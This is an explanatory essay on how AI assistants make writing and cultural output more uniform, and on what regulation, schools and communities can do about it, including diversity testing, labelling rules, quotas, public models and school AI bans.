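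Standardisation helps recombination when it applies to form and not content. Scientists, for example, gain from a common notation because they use it to write down different results. Among competing models, Qiu and colleagues found something closer to the reverse, with similar content in different forms. This doesn't refute Ghafouri, because their models were all answering the same requests, while he is concerned with people in different fields who ask different things. A better test would follow two fields that adopted AI at different times and check whether each began to borrow more from the other without its own range of ideas narrowing.

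## What regulation and public policy can change

A rule that binds every provider could help where each writer gains from a uniform assistant but writers as a group lose. In the earlier example with 100 writers, a more varied model would do no good if they all went back to the old one for a small personal gain. A law could take the old one off the market, but it would have to define "more varied" precisely enough for a court to apply. The EU's AI Act contains no such definition. Most rules that affect variety have some other purpose, such as preventing deception or supporting local film and music.

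| Instrument | Cause it acts on | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to show or mention other answers | Defaults that present one answer as *the* answer | Proposal |
| Duty to measure and report variety | Firms that never check, or have no reason to change | Proposal |
| Labels and machine-readable marks | AI text returning unnoticed as training data | EU law, now applies |
| Summaries of training data | Hidden gaps and shared sources | EU law, now applies |
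| Copyright exceptions for archives | Local material missing from the data | Law in some countries |
| Quotas and discoverability rules | Few local works among those on offer | Law for broadcasting and streaming, not for chatbots |
| Competition and procurement rules | Reliance on a few models | General law, with no test of variety |
| Public models | Weak commercial interest in small languages | Programmes in several countries |

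### A duty to show other answers

Shur-Ofry (2023), in *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, defines multiplicity as exposing users to a range of possible answers and narratives, or at least alerting them that the range exists. The article, which the Indiana Law Journal published in 2025, starts from some small trials with ChatGPT. In one, 26 people asked it for the best television series of the past twenty years. Its answers contained 211 mentions of only 21 series, all of them British or American. The first 211 mentions in replies to an Israeli journalist's Facebook post covered 82 series, 26 of them from elsewhere. (Most of those replies were in Hebrew, so the two lists were bound to differ in content, though not necessarily in length.)

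Shur-Ofry argues that the usual principles of AI regulation, such as explainability, non-discrimination and security, don't address the sameness of AI output. Users are unlikely to ask for an explanation of a sensible recommendation. Recommending *The Sopranos* doesn't discriminate against anyone, and a perfectly secure model can still recommend it every time.

Developers could build multiplicity into the product with a button that generates another answer, more tentative phrasing, or training data from more languages. Tentative phrasing is the weakest of these remedies. ChatGPT told one participant without qualification that the three most important people of the nineteenth century were Napoleon, Queen Victoria and Lincoln. It told another that the choice depended on one's perspective, then named the same three. Shur-Ofry reasonably prefers the second answer, since it may prompt the user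 to look further, but a firm that can meet its duty with a disclaimer has little reason to change what the model offers.

A duty to *show* alternatives would do more. When Shur-Ofry asked for a kosher cheeseburger, ChatGPT suggested non-dairy cheese and mentioned a veggie burger only when asked for other options. A rule could require the first answer to include both options.

The law could impose such a duty in two ways. One is to treat providers as fiduciaries, who, like doctors and lawyers, must act in the interest of the people who trust them. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed this for companies that hold personal data, and Shur-Ofry finds the same mix of trust and unequal knowledge between chatbots and their users. But Shur-Ofry concedes that a person who asked for a recipe and got a good one could hardly prove a breach, because the harm falls on society over time. The other way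 is to write multiplicity into AI regulation and companies' codes of ethics. Shur-Ofry's *Beyond Transparency* recommends this for Israel's AI policy, where a small language and a divided society make a narrow worldview more harmful.

Recital 27 of the AI Act, which Shur-Ofry and colleagues point to, is the closest EU law comes to addressing the sameness of AI output. It lists cultural diversity among the ethical principles for AI, but a recital only explains a law and creates no duty of its own.

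Rules on fairness will not reliably make AI output more varied. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) mathematically analyzes assistants that can ask users about their preferences before answering. In its analysis, the best answer depends entirely on what the user has told the assistant, so the assistant can give at most two different answers to a request after one yes-or-no question, and at most eight after three. A stronger preference for fairness increases variety when it leads the assistant to ask more questions, but it can also lead the assistant to ask fewer.

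### What a diversity test would have to specify

Requiring firms to measure and publish the variety of their models' answers would interfere less with what the models write. Shur-Ofry and colleagues want regular checks of variety in new models, which the AI Act does not require. The common objection that nobody can define diversity is a good argument against a general duty to "be diverse", but a test only needs a definition for each kind of request it covers.

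The test should cover requests for which users want different answers. Jain and colleagues have shown that software can identify such requests. Their method sorts a request by type, then asks the model for the kind of variety that suits it, such as another method for a maths problem or another genre for a story. This increased variety where people want it without altering single correct answers. A regulator could use the same sorting to exempt drug doses, legal deadlines and anything else for which another rule requires a uniform answer. Some requests, like the question about chronic pain in Dhingra's example, need both uniform facts and varied suggestions, so the test would have to score the two separately.

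Political questions are harder. A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A model can satisfy that order and still offer variety by setting out several views in every answer. If it argued for a tax with one user and against it with the next, its answers would be balanced on average, but neither user would get a neutral one. A test of variety should therefore count the views within each answer to a contested question, but compare separate answers when users ask for stories.

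Human answers are the obvious baseline, but the result depends on how many people the regulator asks. When Shur-Ofry and colleagues read three more replies to their question about historical figures, seven of the nine names were new. A fair test must compare equal numbers of answers. Tan and colleagues did this by repeatedly drawing samples of model output as large as the human set.

Another possible baseline is the training data. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses "generative monoculture" to mean output much less diverse than the data available for the task. Comparing output with training data would isolate what the developer's methods removed, and the developer already has the data. But a firm could pass by training on narrower text. If 90% of the metaphors for time in its data were rivers, a model that answered "river" 90% of the time would show no narrowing.

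Testing whether a model flattens the style of particular groups raises a further problem because it requires writing samples linked to traits such as ethnicity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lets more developers process such data, but only to detect biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. The loss of regional expressions probably would not qualify.

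Researchers still disagree about how to measure similarity, so a rule that relied on a single score would be unwise. The test should also exclude bad answers before measuring similarity, since nonsensical answers vary widely and would make the output look more diverse.

The regulator has to test the model with the settings ordinary users get. Otherwise a firm could submit results generated at a temperature its chat window doesn't offer.

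A regulator can only measure sameness across the market by giving all the models the same requests and pooling their answers. Scores that each firm calculates for its own model miss any overlap between firms. Suppose five firms each sell a model that spreads its answers evenly over ten metaphors. All five models get the same score for within-model sameness, but the public gets ten metaphors in total if every model uses the same ones, and fifty if none overlap.

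### Passing with surface variation

A firm could satisfy a careless test without offering a single new idea. Suppose the rule requires that two answers match no more often than two people's do, which was 38% of the time in the earlier example of metaphors for time. The model that answered "river" 98% of the time, and "thief" and "healer" 1% each, would fail. So the firm trains it to alternate evenly among "river", "stream", "brook" and "current". The match rate falls to

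$$4 \times 0.245^2 + 2 \times 0.01^2 \approx 0.24$$

and the model now looks more varied than people, although 98% of its answers still compare time to flowing water.

Tan and colleagues masked names and numbers to remove surface details before measuring similarity, but this defence was not enough. When they prompted Gemini 3.5 Flash for diverse instructional values, its masked problems overlapped in wording about as much as the published curriculum's (0.600 against 0.602) and were slightly less alike in meaning (0.464 against 0.479). A regulator using those two measures would have passed the model. Yet across the models, the tasks themselves changed much less. The vocabulary of problems that ask students to interpret something grew by 91%, but such problems still made up less than 5% of the total.

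This showed up only in a count of what students had to do in the problems. People who know the field have to define the categories for such a count, and categories for maths teaching don't work for obituaries. A regulator would therefore have to pick a few areas where sameness does the most harm, and replace the requests regularly so that firms could not train for them.

This would cost money, mostly for judging the answers. In the teaching study, three AI judges checked whether outputs were acceptable. They disagreed on 1,616 maths problems, and researchers reviewed those by hand, overturning the majority verdict in about a quarter. For essay comments there were 37,056 disagreements, so another AI model settled them and people rechecked 5,000.

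Automation could make some checks faster. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) tested software that checks AI systems against the AI Act. For one chatbot, the software found the same eight problems as a manual expert audit, in 18 hours of work instead of 72. It was checking legal requirements with fairly clear answers, so it may save less time on a judgement about metaphors.

Small developers could fairly object to paying for this, and there is little reason to include them. A model with a thousand users can't make a language uniform, so the duty could apply only above some large number of users. The EU already treats smaller firms differently. Its new regulation simplifies documentation for small and medium-sized firms and for the next size up, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A regulator could also run the simplest tests itself, since Parikh's census covered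 105 models with only about 80,000 one-word answers. No such duty exists yet, so there is no evidence that publishing the scores would lead firms to change anything.

### Labels and marks

Most of the AI Act's transparency obligations have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that the Omnibus kept that date for them but postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Chatbots must now identify themselves as AI, publishers must label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest, and providers must mark AI output in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking requirement, according to Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software.

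A voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has opened for signature, sets out how to comply. Once the Commission and the EU's AI Board have approved it as adequate, firms that sign can use it to show that they meet the obligations (European Commission, 2026).

According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), the rules on marking and labelling are meant to reduce deception and manipulation. They may well do that, but labelling a text does not make it any less similar to other texts. One system audited in *Governance-as-Code* produced 3,500 marketing texts a day without the machine-readable mark the rules require. Adding the mark would have met that requirement, but the texts would still have shared one brand voice. The audit also found that the company had trained this voice on 18 months of its old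 copy and kept no record of what was overrepresented there, a gap that has much more to do with sameness than the missing mark does.

The exceptions also cover some of the most common ways of writing with AI. Publishers don't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Media companies that sign the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures for this, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The duty to mark output doesn't apply to tools that only assist with standard editing. Much of the polishing that reduced variety in the experiments by Sourati and colleagues could therefore go unmarked.

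Marks could still help indirectly, by letting developers keep AI text out of training data. In the earlier example of the disappearing healer, the metaphor stayed more common when a larger share of the text was human. This works only if the marks survive copying and editing, and if developers want to filter. Marks also can't identify text written by people who have picked up a model's habits.

### What goes into the training data

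The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and older ones have until August 2027. The Commission's template covers the main datasets and websites as well as AI-written data. Researchers could use the summaries to check which languages are missing and whether rival models were trained on the output of the same AI model.

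But a list of sources is of little use for predicting how a model will answer. It would not explain why two DeepSeek models with the same base differed so much in Parikh's census. A summary is also not detailed enough for the comparison in *Narrowing the Horizon*, so a regulator who wanted that comparison would need access to the data themselves or have to trust the firm's own figures.

Some material is missing from training data because nobody has digitised it. Shur-Ofry (2025), in *AI Governance as Regulation of Collective Memory*, points to the letters, diaries and photographs in museums and archives. Copyright lasts so long that it can prevent the scanning of items several generations old. Some countries have therefore adopted copyright exceptions that let these institutions digitise whole collections.

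Digitising a diary acts on a real cause of sameness, but it does not make a model write like the diarist. The diary would be a tiny part of the data, and training and sampling lose rare forms first. The diary may do more good if the assistant shows people the original. American fair use doctrine makes that harder, because it favours partial and transformative uses over complete copies. Shur-Ofry suggests interpreting the doctrine more generously for historical material, which would let users see the diarist's own words instead of a summary in the model's style.

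### Quotas without a catalogue

Cultural policy has long reserved some room for local work. The UNESCO Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions, adopted in 2005, lets countries take measures, including rules on language, to give domestic works a place among those available. It has more than 150 parties, not including the United States. In 2017 the parties adopted guidelines for applying it to digital media.

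UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence deals with language more directly. It encourages states to examine how language technology affects the nuances of human expression and mentions the possible loss of endangered languages and local dialects. The Recommendation is not binding, and examining these effects would not by itself remedy them.

EU law requires video-on-demand services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to display those works prominently. Canada's Online Streaming Act of 2023 lets the regulator set conditions on how easily people come across Canadian programmes, but forbids it from requiring a particular algorithm. This is a useful precedent for AI, since a law could require a result and let firms decide how to achieve it.

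Regulators could apply a quota to a chatbot's recommendations, since it has no catalogue. Under a 30% rule, about 63 of the 211 mentions in Shur-Ofry's television trial would have had to be of series from outside Britain and America. This would have changed the kind of series on the list, which higher temperatures and prompts for diversity failed to do in the later study with eight models. But ChatGPT could have met the quota by recommending one Korean series 63 times, which would have lengthened the list only from 21 series to 22. The rule would therefore also have to require a minimum number of different titles.

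Quotas for local works in an assistant's recommendations also raise an objection of principle, because the state would be dictating part of an opinion. A streaming service can stock a Danish drama without endorsing it, but an assistant that names the drama as one of the best is judging its quality. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by requiring a separate list of local works next to the answer, much as streaming services display them in a separate row. Quotas would do almost nothing for ordinary prose, because a metaphor or a sentence rhythm, unlike a series, usually has no country of origin.

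### More suppliers

In the 2025 essay, Shur-Ofry argues that competition policy should keep several models available, because different users would then see somewhat different accounts of the past even if each used only one model. The earlier article lists two ways to do this: enforcing antitrust law, and making large companies share data with smaller ones. Both could bring new firms into the market, but data sharing might also make their models more alike, since the new firms would train them on the large companies' text.

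The study by Shur-Ofry and colleagues allows a rough comparison between adding suppliers and changing settings. At a low temperature, six models together named 14 different cities in 180 answers. One model named an average of 13.6 in 30 answers when the temperature was raised and the prompt asked for diverse perspectives. Six models with both changes named 41. In this small test with old models, changing one model's settings and prompt increased variety about as much as adding five competitors, and combining the two approaches worked best. A competition authority that accepted six suppliers as sufficient would therefore fix only part of the problem.

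Governments also create monocultures when they buy AI systems. An education ministry that gives every school the same assistant does more to make output uniform than most private customers could. EU procurement law already lets public buyers divide a contract into lots and limit how many one bidder can win. That guarantees several suppliers but, judging by Parikh's census, it doesn't guarantee that their assistants will give different answers.

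A ministry choosing a second AI supplier for schools could judge bidders partly by how many new ideas their models add. It would give all bidders the same 100 requests, have teachers mark which ideas the first supplier's model had not already offered, and award points for the good ones. A slightly weaker model with many new ideas could then beat a stronger one that mostly repeats the first supplier's. Schools would have to pay for training and support on two systems, so this makes sense for tasks that benefit from variety, such as lesson ideas and writing help, but makes little sense for payroll.

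### Public and regional models

Private firms have little reason to cover a small community's history in its own language. Shur-Ofry treats collective memory as a public good, like street lighting, which markets tend to undersupply because everyone can use it. Japan, Germany, France and South Korea have built, funded or otherwise supported language models, according to the 2025 essay. Apertus, which two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released in September 2025, is a well-documented example. Its training data cover more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and about 40% are not in English. The developers also published its training methods and the means to reconstruct its data.

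Whether such models write differently still needs testing. Shur-Ofry predicts that public models would "presumably" use local data and so give local narratives more prominence. The study of television series gives some reason for doubt. Two of its eight models came from AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, and they still named almost only English-language series. This isn't a fair test of a public model, because the questions were in English and the company is commercial, but it does show that a developer's nationality doesn't guarantee local content. A public model may also lose its local character in post-training, particularly if its example answers come from the same commercial models that everyone else uses.

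A proper test would give Apertus and a commercial model of similar size the same open-ended requests in Romansh, German and English, and compare their answers with those of Swiss speakers. Testing the base versions too would show whether any difference between the models had survived post-training. If Apertus differed only in Romansh, it would be valuable to Romansh speakers but would not make what people write in English more varied.

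Even a very different model needs users. Suppose that a commercial model and a public one each give two users the same answer 90% of the time, and that their answers never coincide with each other's:

| Share of people who use the public model | Chance that two random people get the same answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 90% |
| 2% | 86% |
| 10% | 74% |
| 30% | 52% |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on adoption, which the state could increase by putting the model in schools and public offices. But wider use would make the free-speech objection more serious, because whoever chooses the model's training data would influence how more people remember the past. Governments do use such power. China's 2023 rules for generative AI, for example, require services to uphold "core socialist values".

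Shur-Ofry's answer is to have public models alongside a diverse private market, and public broadcasting suggests further safeguards. Many countries fund a broadcaster but keep ministers out of its editorial decisions. A public model could likewise have an independent board, and open data would let outsiders check what the board had left out. These safeguards work best where courts and the press are already independent. In a country without independent courts and media, a state model with 30% of users might make answers more varied by the measure in the table but make dissenting ones harder to find.

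## What education can change

Schools could help people keep their own ways of writing, but they also standardise writing. Pupils learn one spelling, one grammar and often one essay plan, and many lose marks for departing from them. Teaching meant to counter AI sameness therefore has to work within an institution that already favours uniform writing.

### The filter before the model

The researchers who coined the term "digital accents" measured part of this preference in early 2024, when they surveyed 259 teachers at American schools with Spanish-English dual-language programmes. They asked how acceptable it was for pupils to use African American English, or another non-standard variety, at each stage of writing, and also asked about mixing languages.

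Of the 259 teachers, 65 called non-standard varieties "extremely acceptable" at the brainstorming stage and 58 did at the drafting stage. Of the seven who changed their answer, five chose "very acceptable" and two chose "somewhat acceptable". The number choosing "extremely acceptable" kept declining up to publication, while the number choosing "not at all acceptable" rose. Answers about mixing Spanish and English followed a similar pattern.

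Seven teachers out of 259 is a small change for one stage, and the survey recorded opinions, not what pupils deleted. But these teachers work with two languages every day, so teachers elsewhere may well be stricter. Small losses also add up. If 30% of pupils use a certain dialect form in their notes, and a fifth of those still using it drop it at each of four later stages, the share falls to 24%, 19%, 15% and then 12%. A language model that matched the published texts would then produce the form 12% of the time, and a cautious sampling rule might remove it entirely.

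This filter is incomplete, because people also write on social media, where no teacher or editor checks their grammar. The same researchers think that models probably learned from plenty of African American English there. Yet in a 2024 experiment, popular models were much more likely to recommend the death penalty for an imaginary defendant whose testimony contained features of that dialect. Including more dialect in the data is evidently not enough if the model also learns a bias against it. The people who rate models' answers went to school too, so schools may influence models through the raters' taste as well as through the texts.

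### Lessons about standard language

Pupils need the standard variety for exams and many jobs, so schools should keep teaching it, but they can teach it as one variety with particular uses rather than as the only correct English. In African American English, for example, "she be working" means that she usually works, not that she is working right now. An AI assistant that changes it to "she is working" therefore changes the meaning. A pupil who knows the rule can notice this and reject the edit, while one who has learned that the form is wrong will probably accept it.

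Research on stereotypes suggests that people who meet one striking exception tend to treat it as a special case and keep the stereotype, while many mild exceptions are more likely to change it. This is why the digital-accents researchers expect little from optional accents in chatbots. By the same reasoning, one dialect day a year would achieve little, and dialect examples spread through ordinary lessons would achieve more. A school could test this by comparing how many dialect forms pupils with and without such lessons keep when an AI assistant suggests edits to their writing.

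Teachers would need the lessons too, since they decide what counts as finished work.

### Learning is not the same as variety

Most studies of AI in education measure whether students learn more, not whether they write differently from one another. If an AI assistant gives thirty pupils the same excellent explanation of the French Revolution, their test scores may rise while their essays become more alike.

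By the end of June 2026, Stanford University's AI Hub for Education had collected 1,686 papers on AI relevant to schools. Only 52 met the standard for strong causal evidence in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues. The collection contains more causal studies than that. Of the 868 papers in the latest update, 201 were experiments or close substitutes, and 32 papers met the standard after a language model did the first screening and people read 97. Even so, five new studies of students in American schools is very little evidence for a country that is already writing rules for them.

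The review sorts outcomes into literacy, numeracy, science and technology, other academic results, and social and emotional ones, with no category for variety. Its main finding is that AI seems more likely to help students when they use it to understand something than when they have it do the work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Schwartz (2026) covered the review for the trade newspaper Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* and noted that almost all the promising uses came with caveats.

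*The education of an AI skeptic* (Deming, 2026) gives a more favourable count. Of 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, 49 had broadly positive results, 16 had mixed or null results and 10 had negative results. Nine of the 14 studies known to have registered their plans in advance were positive, about the same proportion. Deming, an economist, takes this as a sign that unpublished failures are not a serious problem, but 14 studies are too few to settle it. There is also reason for caution about summaries in this field, since *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports on an audit that found serious flaws in research that combines such studies. Deming's count also covers learning results, so it can't settle questions about variety.

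Some of the necessary data may already exist. The Stanford review includes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 American undergraduates studied an unfamiliar technical topic and wrote an analytical essay, using either AI or traditional resources. They later wrote again without AI. If the researchers kept the texts, they could compare how similar the essays were in each group, both during and after AI use.

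### Writing first and asking later

Many teachers tell students to think before they open a chatbot, and Deming gives similar advice. This could protect variety, because a student who has already chosen a subject is less likely to anchor on the chatbot's first idea. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment probably anchored in this way.

The best-known study of the order in which people work with and without AI is by Kosmyna and co-authors (2025), who recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that those who used ChatGPT showed the weakest connections between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. They also remained less engaged when they later wrote without it.

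That last finding comes from a final session with only 18 people. In it, former ChatGPT users wrote unaided, while people who had been writing unaided used ChatGPT. The two groups therefore differed both in how they had written before and in whether they now used ChatGPT, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of order. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation of the study. Weaker connectivity also doesn't show that the essays were alike.

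Kumar and co-authors (2025) ran two much larger randomised experiments, with 1,100 participants in total. Some participants received direct answers from a language model, some received coaching from it, and some worked alone. Assistance could improve people's creative performance while they had it, but it may have hindered them when they later worked without it. A school chatbot that coaches students instead of giving them answers may therefore still do harm.

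The evidence on timing in the Stanford review is mixed, and again it concerns learning:

- Two experiments with American students beyond high school found no significant benefit from changing when help arrived. The changes were to require an attempt first, or to offer help when a student seemed stuck.
- Delayed feedback made no difference to the writing of German high school students, but it improved the code that American adults wrote.
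- In Spain, university students whose access to AI depended on an adaptive system did better on a reading test than students with unrestricted access, but not significantly better than students with none.

Among 42 American undergraduates in a visual analytics course, those who had to answer before consulting AI rated it less credible afterward than those who could use it freely. Students who trust AI less may copy less from it, which could make their work more varied, though the experiment did not test this.

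Writing a first draft alone protects a student's ideas better than their style if an AI assistant then rewrites it. In experiments by Sourati and colleagues, AI rewriting left the meaning of finished drafts almost intact but usually reduced the variety of style. A student who wants to keep both would do better to ask the assistant for comments instead of a new version.

Even comments can make a class's essays more alike, especially if they mostly suggest mechanical fixes, as the AI comments did in the study of teaching materials. In a trial, researchers could give some classes AI comments on their finished drafts, others an AI rewrite and others a teacher's comments, then measure how similar the final essays were.

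### Teaching students to ask for something specific

Prompting is the one classroom skill here with a direct test of variety, although no student took part in it. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, researchers took 1,375 existing student essays, about half on car-free cities and half on the American electoral college. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite every essay in three ways:

- *Minimal*: improve the essay.
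- *Specific*: strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, make the paragraphs follow more logically, and keep the student's own perspective.
- *Delegated*: rewrite the essay "in your own way".

GPT-5, a larger model from the same company, then scored five features of each essay on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how much the variance of those scores changed from the originals:

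| Feature | Minimal | Specific | Delegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohesion (how well the parts connect) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
| Originality of structure | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of perspectives | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The essays varied less in cohesion because almost all of them rose to the same level. With the minimal prompt, the average for the least cohesive third rose from 2.09 to 4.07 and for the most cohesive third from 3.49 to 4.12, which shrank the gap between them from 1.40 points to 0.05. Much of this is welcome, since variety that comes from disconnected paragraphs is not useful.

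Whether AI made the essays more or less alike in depth of argument depended on the prompt, and this held for both topics. The researchers suggest that a vague request lets the model apply its usual template, while specific instructions make it respond to what each essay contains. They conclude that homogenisation is "not an intrinsic property of AI but a function of interaction design".

The first half of that conclusion goes too far. Only one of the five features changed direction. Cohesion and originality of structure narrowed under every prompt, and the researchers tried only one model. A prompt that preserved them may exist (perhaps "keep my paragraphs in their order and leave my transitions alone"), but the three prompts tested don't show that one does. The results do show that the request affects how much variety is lost and where, so AI doesn't narrow all writing by a fixed amount.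 They don't show how much variety would remain under the best possible prompt.

The spread of scores is an imperfect measure of how much essays differ, because two essays can score differently while making the same point. Suppose every essay on car-free cities now includes the objection that buses cost too much. If some develop it in two steps and others in four, their scores for depth will vary, although the idea is the same. Essays can also get the same score for cohesion while connecting their paragraphs in different ways. Embeddings or a count of the actual arguments would help to distinguish these cases.

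Teaching everybody the same good prompt, for example through a ministry's textbook, could also create a new kind of sameness. The specific prompt called for counterarguments and rebuttals in each essay, and the average score for range of perspectives rose from 1.62 to 3.43. A reader of thirty such essays might appreciate the arguments but still tire of seeing an objection raised and rebutted in every one.

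A better lesson would teach students to supply material that nobody else has. A student writing about car-free cities could tell the assistant about a grandmother's bus route, a shop that closed when its street was closed to cars, and what the neighbours said about both. Ghods and colleagues found that models wrote in more varied styles when given half a story to continue, which fits this approach, though their comparison had weaknesses.

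Students may also need some skill with AI to benefit from it. In an experiment by Anand and Idan, which the Stanford review includes, 179 undergraduates at one American university studied machine learning with ChatGPT or with other resources. Those who were better at prompting AI and at filtering and checking its output learned more from ChatGPT, and their college grades did not explain the difference. This supports lessons in using AI, but the experiment measured knowledge, so it does not show that such lessons would make anyone's writing more distinctive.

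### Marks for a student's own voice

Students who learn the specific prompt may have no reason to use it. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, GPT-5 also rated the overall quality of each essay from 1 to 6:

| Version of the essay | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Student's original | 2.69 |
| Specific prompt | 4.23 |
| Minimal prompt | 4.55 |
| Delegated prompt | 4.74 |

Under GPT-5's marking, the student who hands the whole task to AI gets the highest mark. If teachers marked the same way, they would have to add about half a point for a student's own voice to make using a specific prompt worthwhile, and about two points to make writing unaided worthwhile. Teachers may mark differently, because AI judges tend to favour AI-written text. But if teachers rank the work in the same order, students will usually follow the marking scheme over any lesson about variety.

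Changing how teachers mark writing would address the writers' dilemma. It is one of the few measures a single teacher can introduce next week, though the hard part is deciding what to reward.

Teachers could give credit for differing from the rest of the class. This rewards variety directly, but it also rewards strange metaphors that serve no purpose, and it makes each student's mark depend on what the others wrote. Teachers could instead compare an essay with the same student's earlier work, written under supervision. They then wouldn't have to define any dialect or decide how a group of people ought to sound. But students are supposed to change as they learn, and rewarding them for sounding as they did last year would penalise those who improved most.

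Teachers could instead ask students to explain their choices aloud, such as why the essay opens with a bus route, what the assistant suggested and what they turned down. A student who used AI can still answer well, so this rewards judgement rather than avoiding AI. Ten minutes each for thirty students adds up to five hours per assignment, though, and the format favours confident speakers. Written notes on two or three decisions would take less time, but an assistant could write those as well.

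However teachers assess "voice", they can end up rewarding students for meeting expectations. A teacher who thinks a Mexican American student's authentic voice must include Spanish may mark down the student's plain, funny essay about chess. Style varies more within groups than between them, so a teacher can't infer a student's voice from a surname.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* suggests another way, giving more weight to features that stay varied after AI rewriting, such as range of perspectives. I would be careful with this, because the remaining differences may come from the model's response to the essay and not from the student. In the paper's data, the specific prompt more than doubled the average score for range of perspectives, so a teacher who marked that feature would mostly be rewarding the prompt.

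### AI literacy

A lesson about sameness could start with all the students giving a chatbot the same request and comparing the answers. Judging by Parikh's census, a class of thirty that asked for a tree would get 28 or 29 oaks. Each answer looks sensible on its own, so students would notice the repetition only when they saw the answers side by side.

Stephen Aguilar, who leads a centre on generative AI at the University of Southern California, recommends that teachers put their assignments into popular chatbots to see what comes out (Medzerian, 2026, *Is AI making everyone's writing the same?*). He also wants assignments in which students question the output together. A teacher who has read several chatbot answers to an essay question will recognise another, and may decide to ask a better question, such as one about the students' own street.

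Official frameworks leave room for such lessons without requiring them. UNESCO's 2024 AI competency framework for students covers a human-centred mindset, ethics, techniques and applications, and system design. A demonstration with thirty oaks would fit under any of the first three. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, obliged organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure sufficient AI literacy among their staff. In a school, this applied to teachers much more than pupils, and a course on privacy and false answers could satisfy it without covering variety.

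Teaching people that other users are getting the same answer from AI helps those who don't realise it. It does much less for a student who already knows this but has an essay due in an hour. AI literacy lessons therefore depend on assignments and marks that give students a reason to use what they have learned.

### Keeping AI out of school

Schools can instead restrict the tool, as the two largest American districts did in September 2026. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that New York City banned AI tools for students through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14, and allowed a limited set of approved tools in high school. Los Angeles announced a one-year moratorium on generative AI on district devices for all of its roughly 378,000 students. The New York rule affects nearly 600,000 students, two thirds of the district's total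 (Klein, 2026, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*).

Both districts had restricted ChatGPT before: Los Angeles banned it in December 2022, and New York blocked it on school devices and networks a month later. By August 2023, New York had reversed its policy and Los Angeles was considering a looser one. This time, organised parents and teachers would resist another reversal. Their campaign is about children's learning, mental health and dependence on technology, so neither district is trying to protect variety of style.

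A ban on AI assistants could make pupils' writing less alike. Pupils who write without an assistant can't take over its phrases, at least not directly. Even a ban that some pupils ignore might reduce sameness more than it reduces use, because two essays share an assistant's patterns only if both writers used one. If 60% of pupils use AI, independently of one another, both writers used it in 36% of pairs. If a ban halves use to 30%, that share falls to 9%.

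School bans on AI are hard to enforce. Days before the start of term, it was still unclear which tools New York's ban covered, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, reports that switching generative AI off for a whole district is very difficult and perhaps impossible. A rule for district devices also doesn't stop students from using AI on their phones at home, where they do much of their essay writing.

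Deming describes a Brown University course with an unenforced ban on AI, where students averaged 96% on a take-home midterm. After the professor announced a supervised, in-person final, many students dropped the course and the average fell to 49%, though the final may also have been harder. Deming objects that such bans punish honest students, who fall behind classmates who ignore the rule. The bans also remove the chance to teach habits that would keep students' work varied, because students who hide their AI use can't discuss with a teacher which suggestions to reject.

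Supervised writing in class avoids most of these problems and needs no district-wide switch. Every student regularly practises finding a first idea and a first sentence alone, and the teacher gets a sample of each student's own style. However, it takes up lesson time, and short timed essays may produce their own sameness, since students under pressure fall back on the plan they have memorised. Schools could limit supervision to planning and a first draft, then allow an assistant for specific later tasks.

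The bans also offer a rare chance to measure their effect on the variety of students' writing. New York's rule changes between eighth and ninth grade, so researchers could compare essays from both grades before and after September 2026. If eighth-graders' writing became more varied relative to ninth-graders', the ban would be a plausible cause. Researchers would need essays on comparable topics from earlier years, including some written in class and some at home. If only the classroom essays changed, the ban would have just moved students' use of the assistant from school to home.

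## What communities, publishers and platforms can do

A radio station, a scientific journal or a project team can change how it uses AI without waiting for a law or a new curriculum. Most that do so are pursuing another goal, such as saving a language or protecting royalties, so greater variety is often a side effect.

### Language data in local hands

Te Hiku Media is a charity that belongs collectively to five Māori tribes (*iwi*) in the far north of New Zealand, according to RNZ, the country's public broadcaster. It wanted to transcribe its archive of native speakers faster, but no software could recognise speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language. *Indigenous ASR* (Mahelona and Jones, 2020) describes how Te Hiku collected more than 300 hours of speech recordings matched to the correct text in ten days and built the first software that could recognise the language.

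Telkom University (2026) reports that the software is 92% accurate for te reo and 82% accurate for bilingual speech. If those figures count words, it gets about one word in twelve wrong in te reo and more than one in six in bilingual speech. It still outperforms similar attempts by large technology companies, according to a Time magazine report cited in *Future-proofing te reo with data science* (Cleary, 2024).

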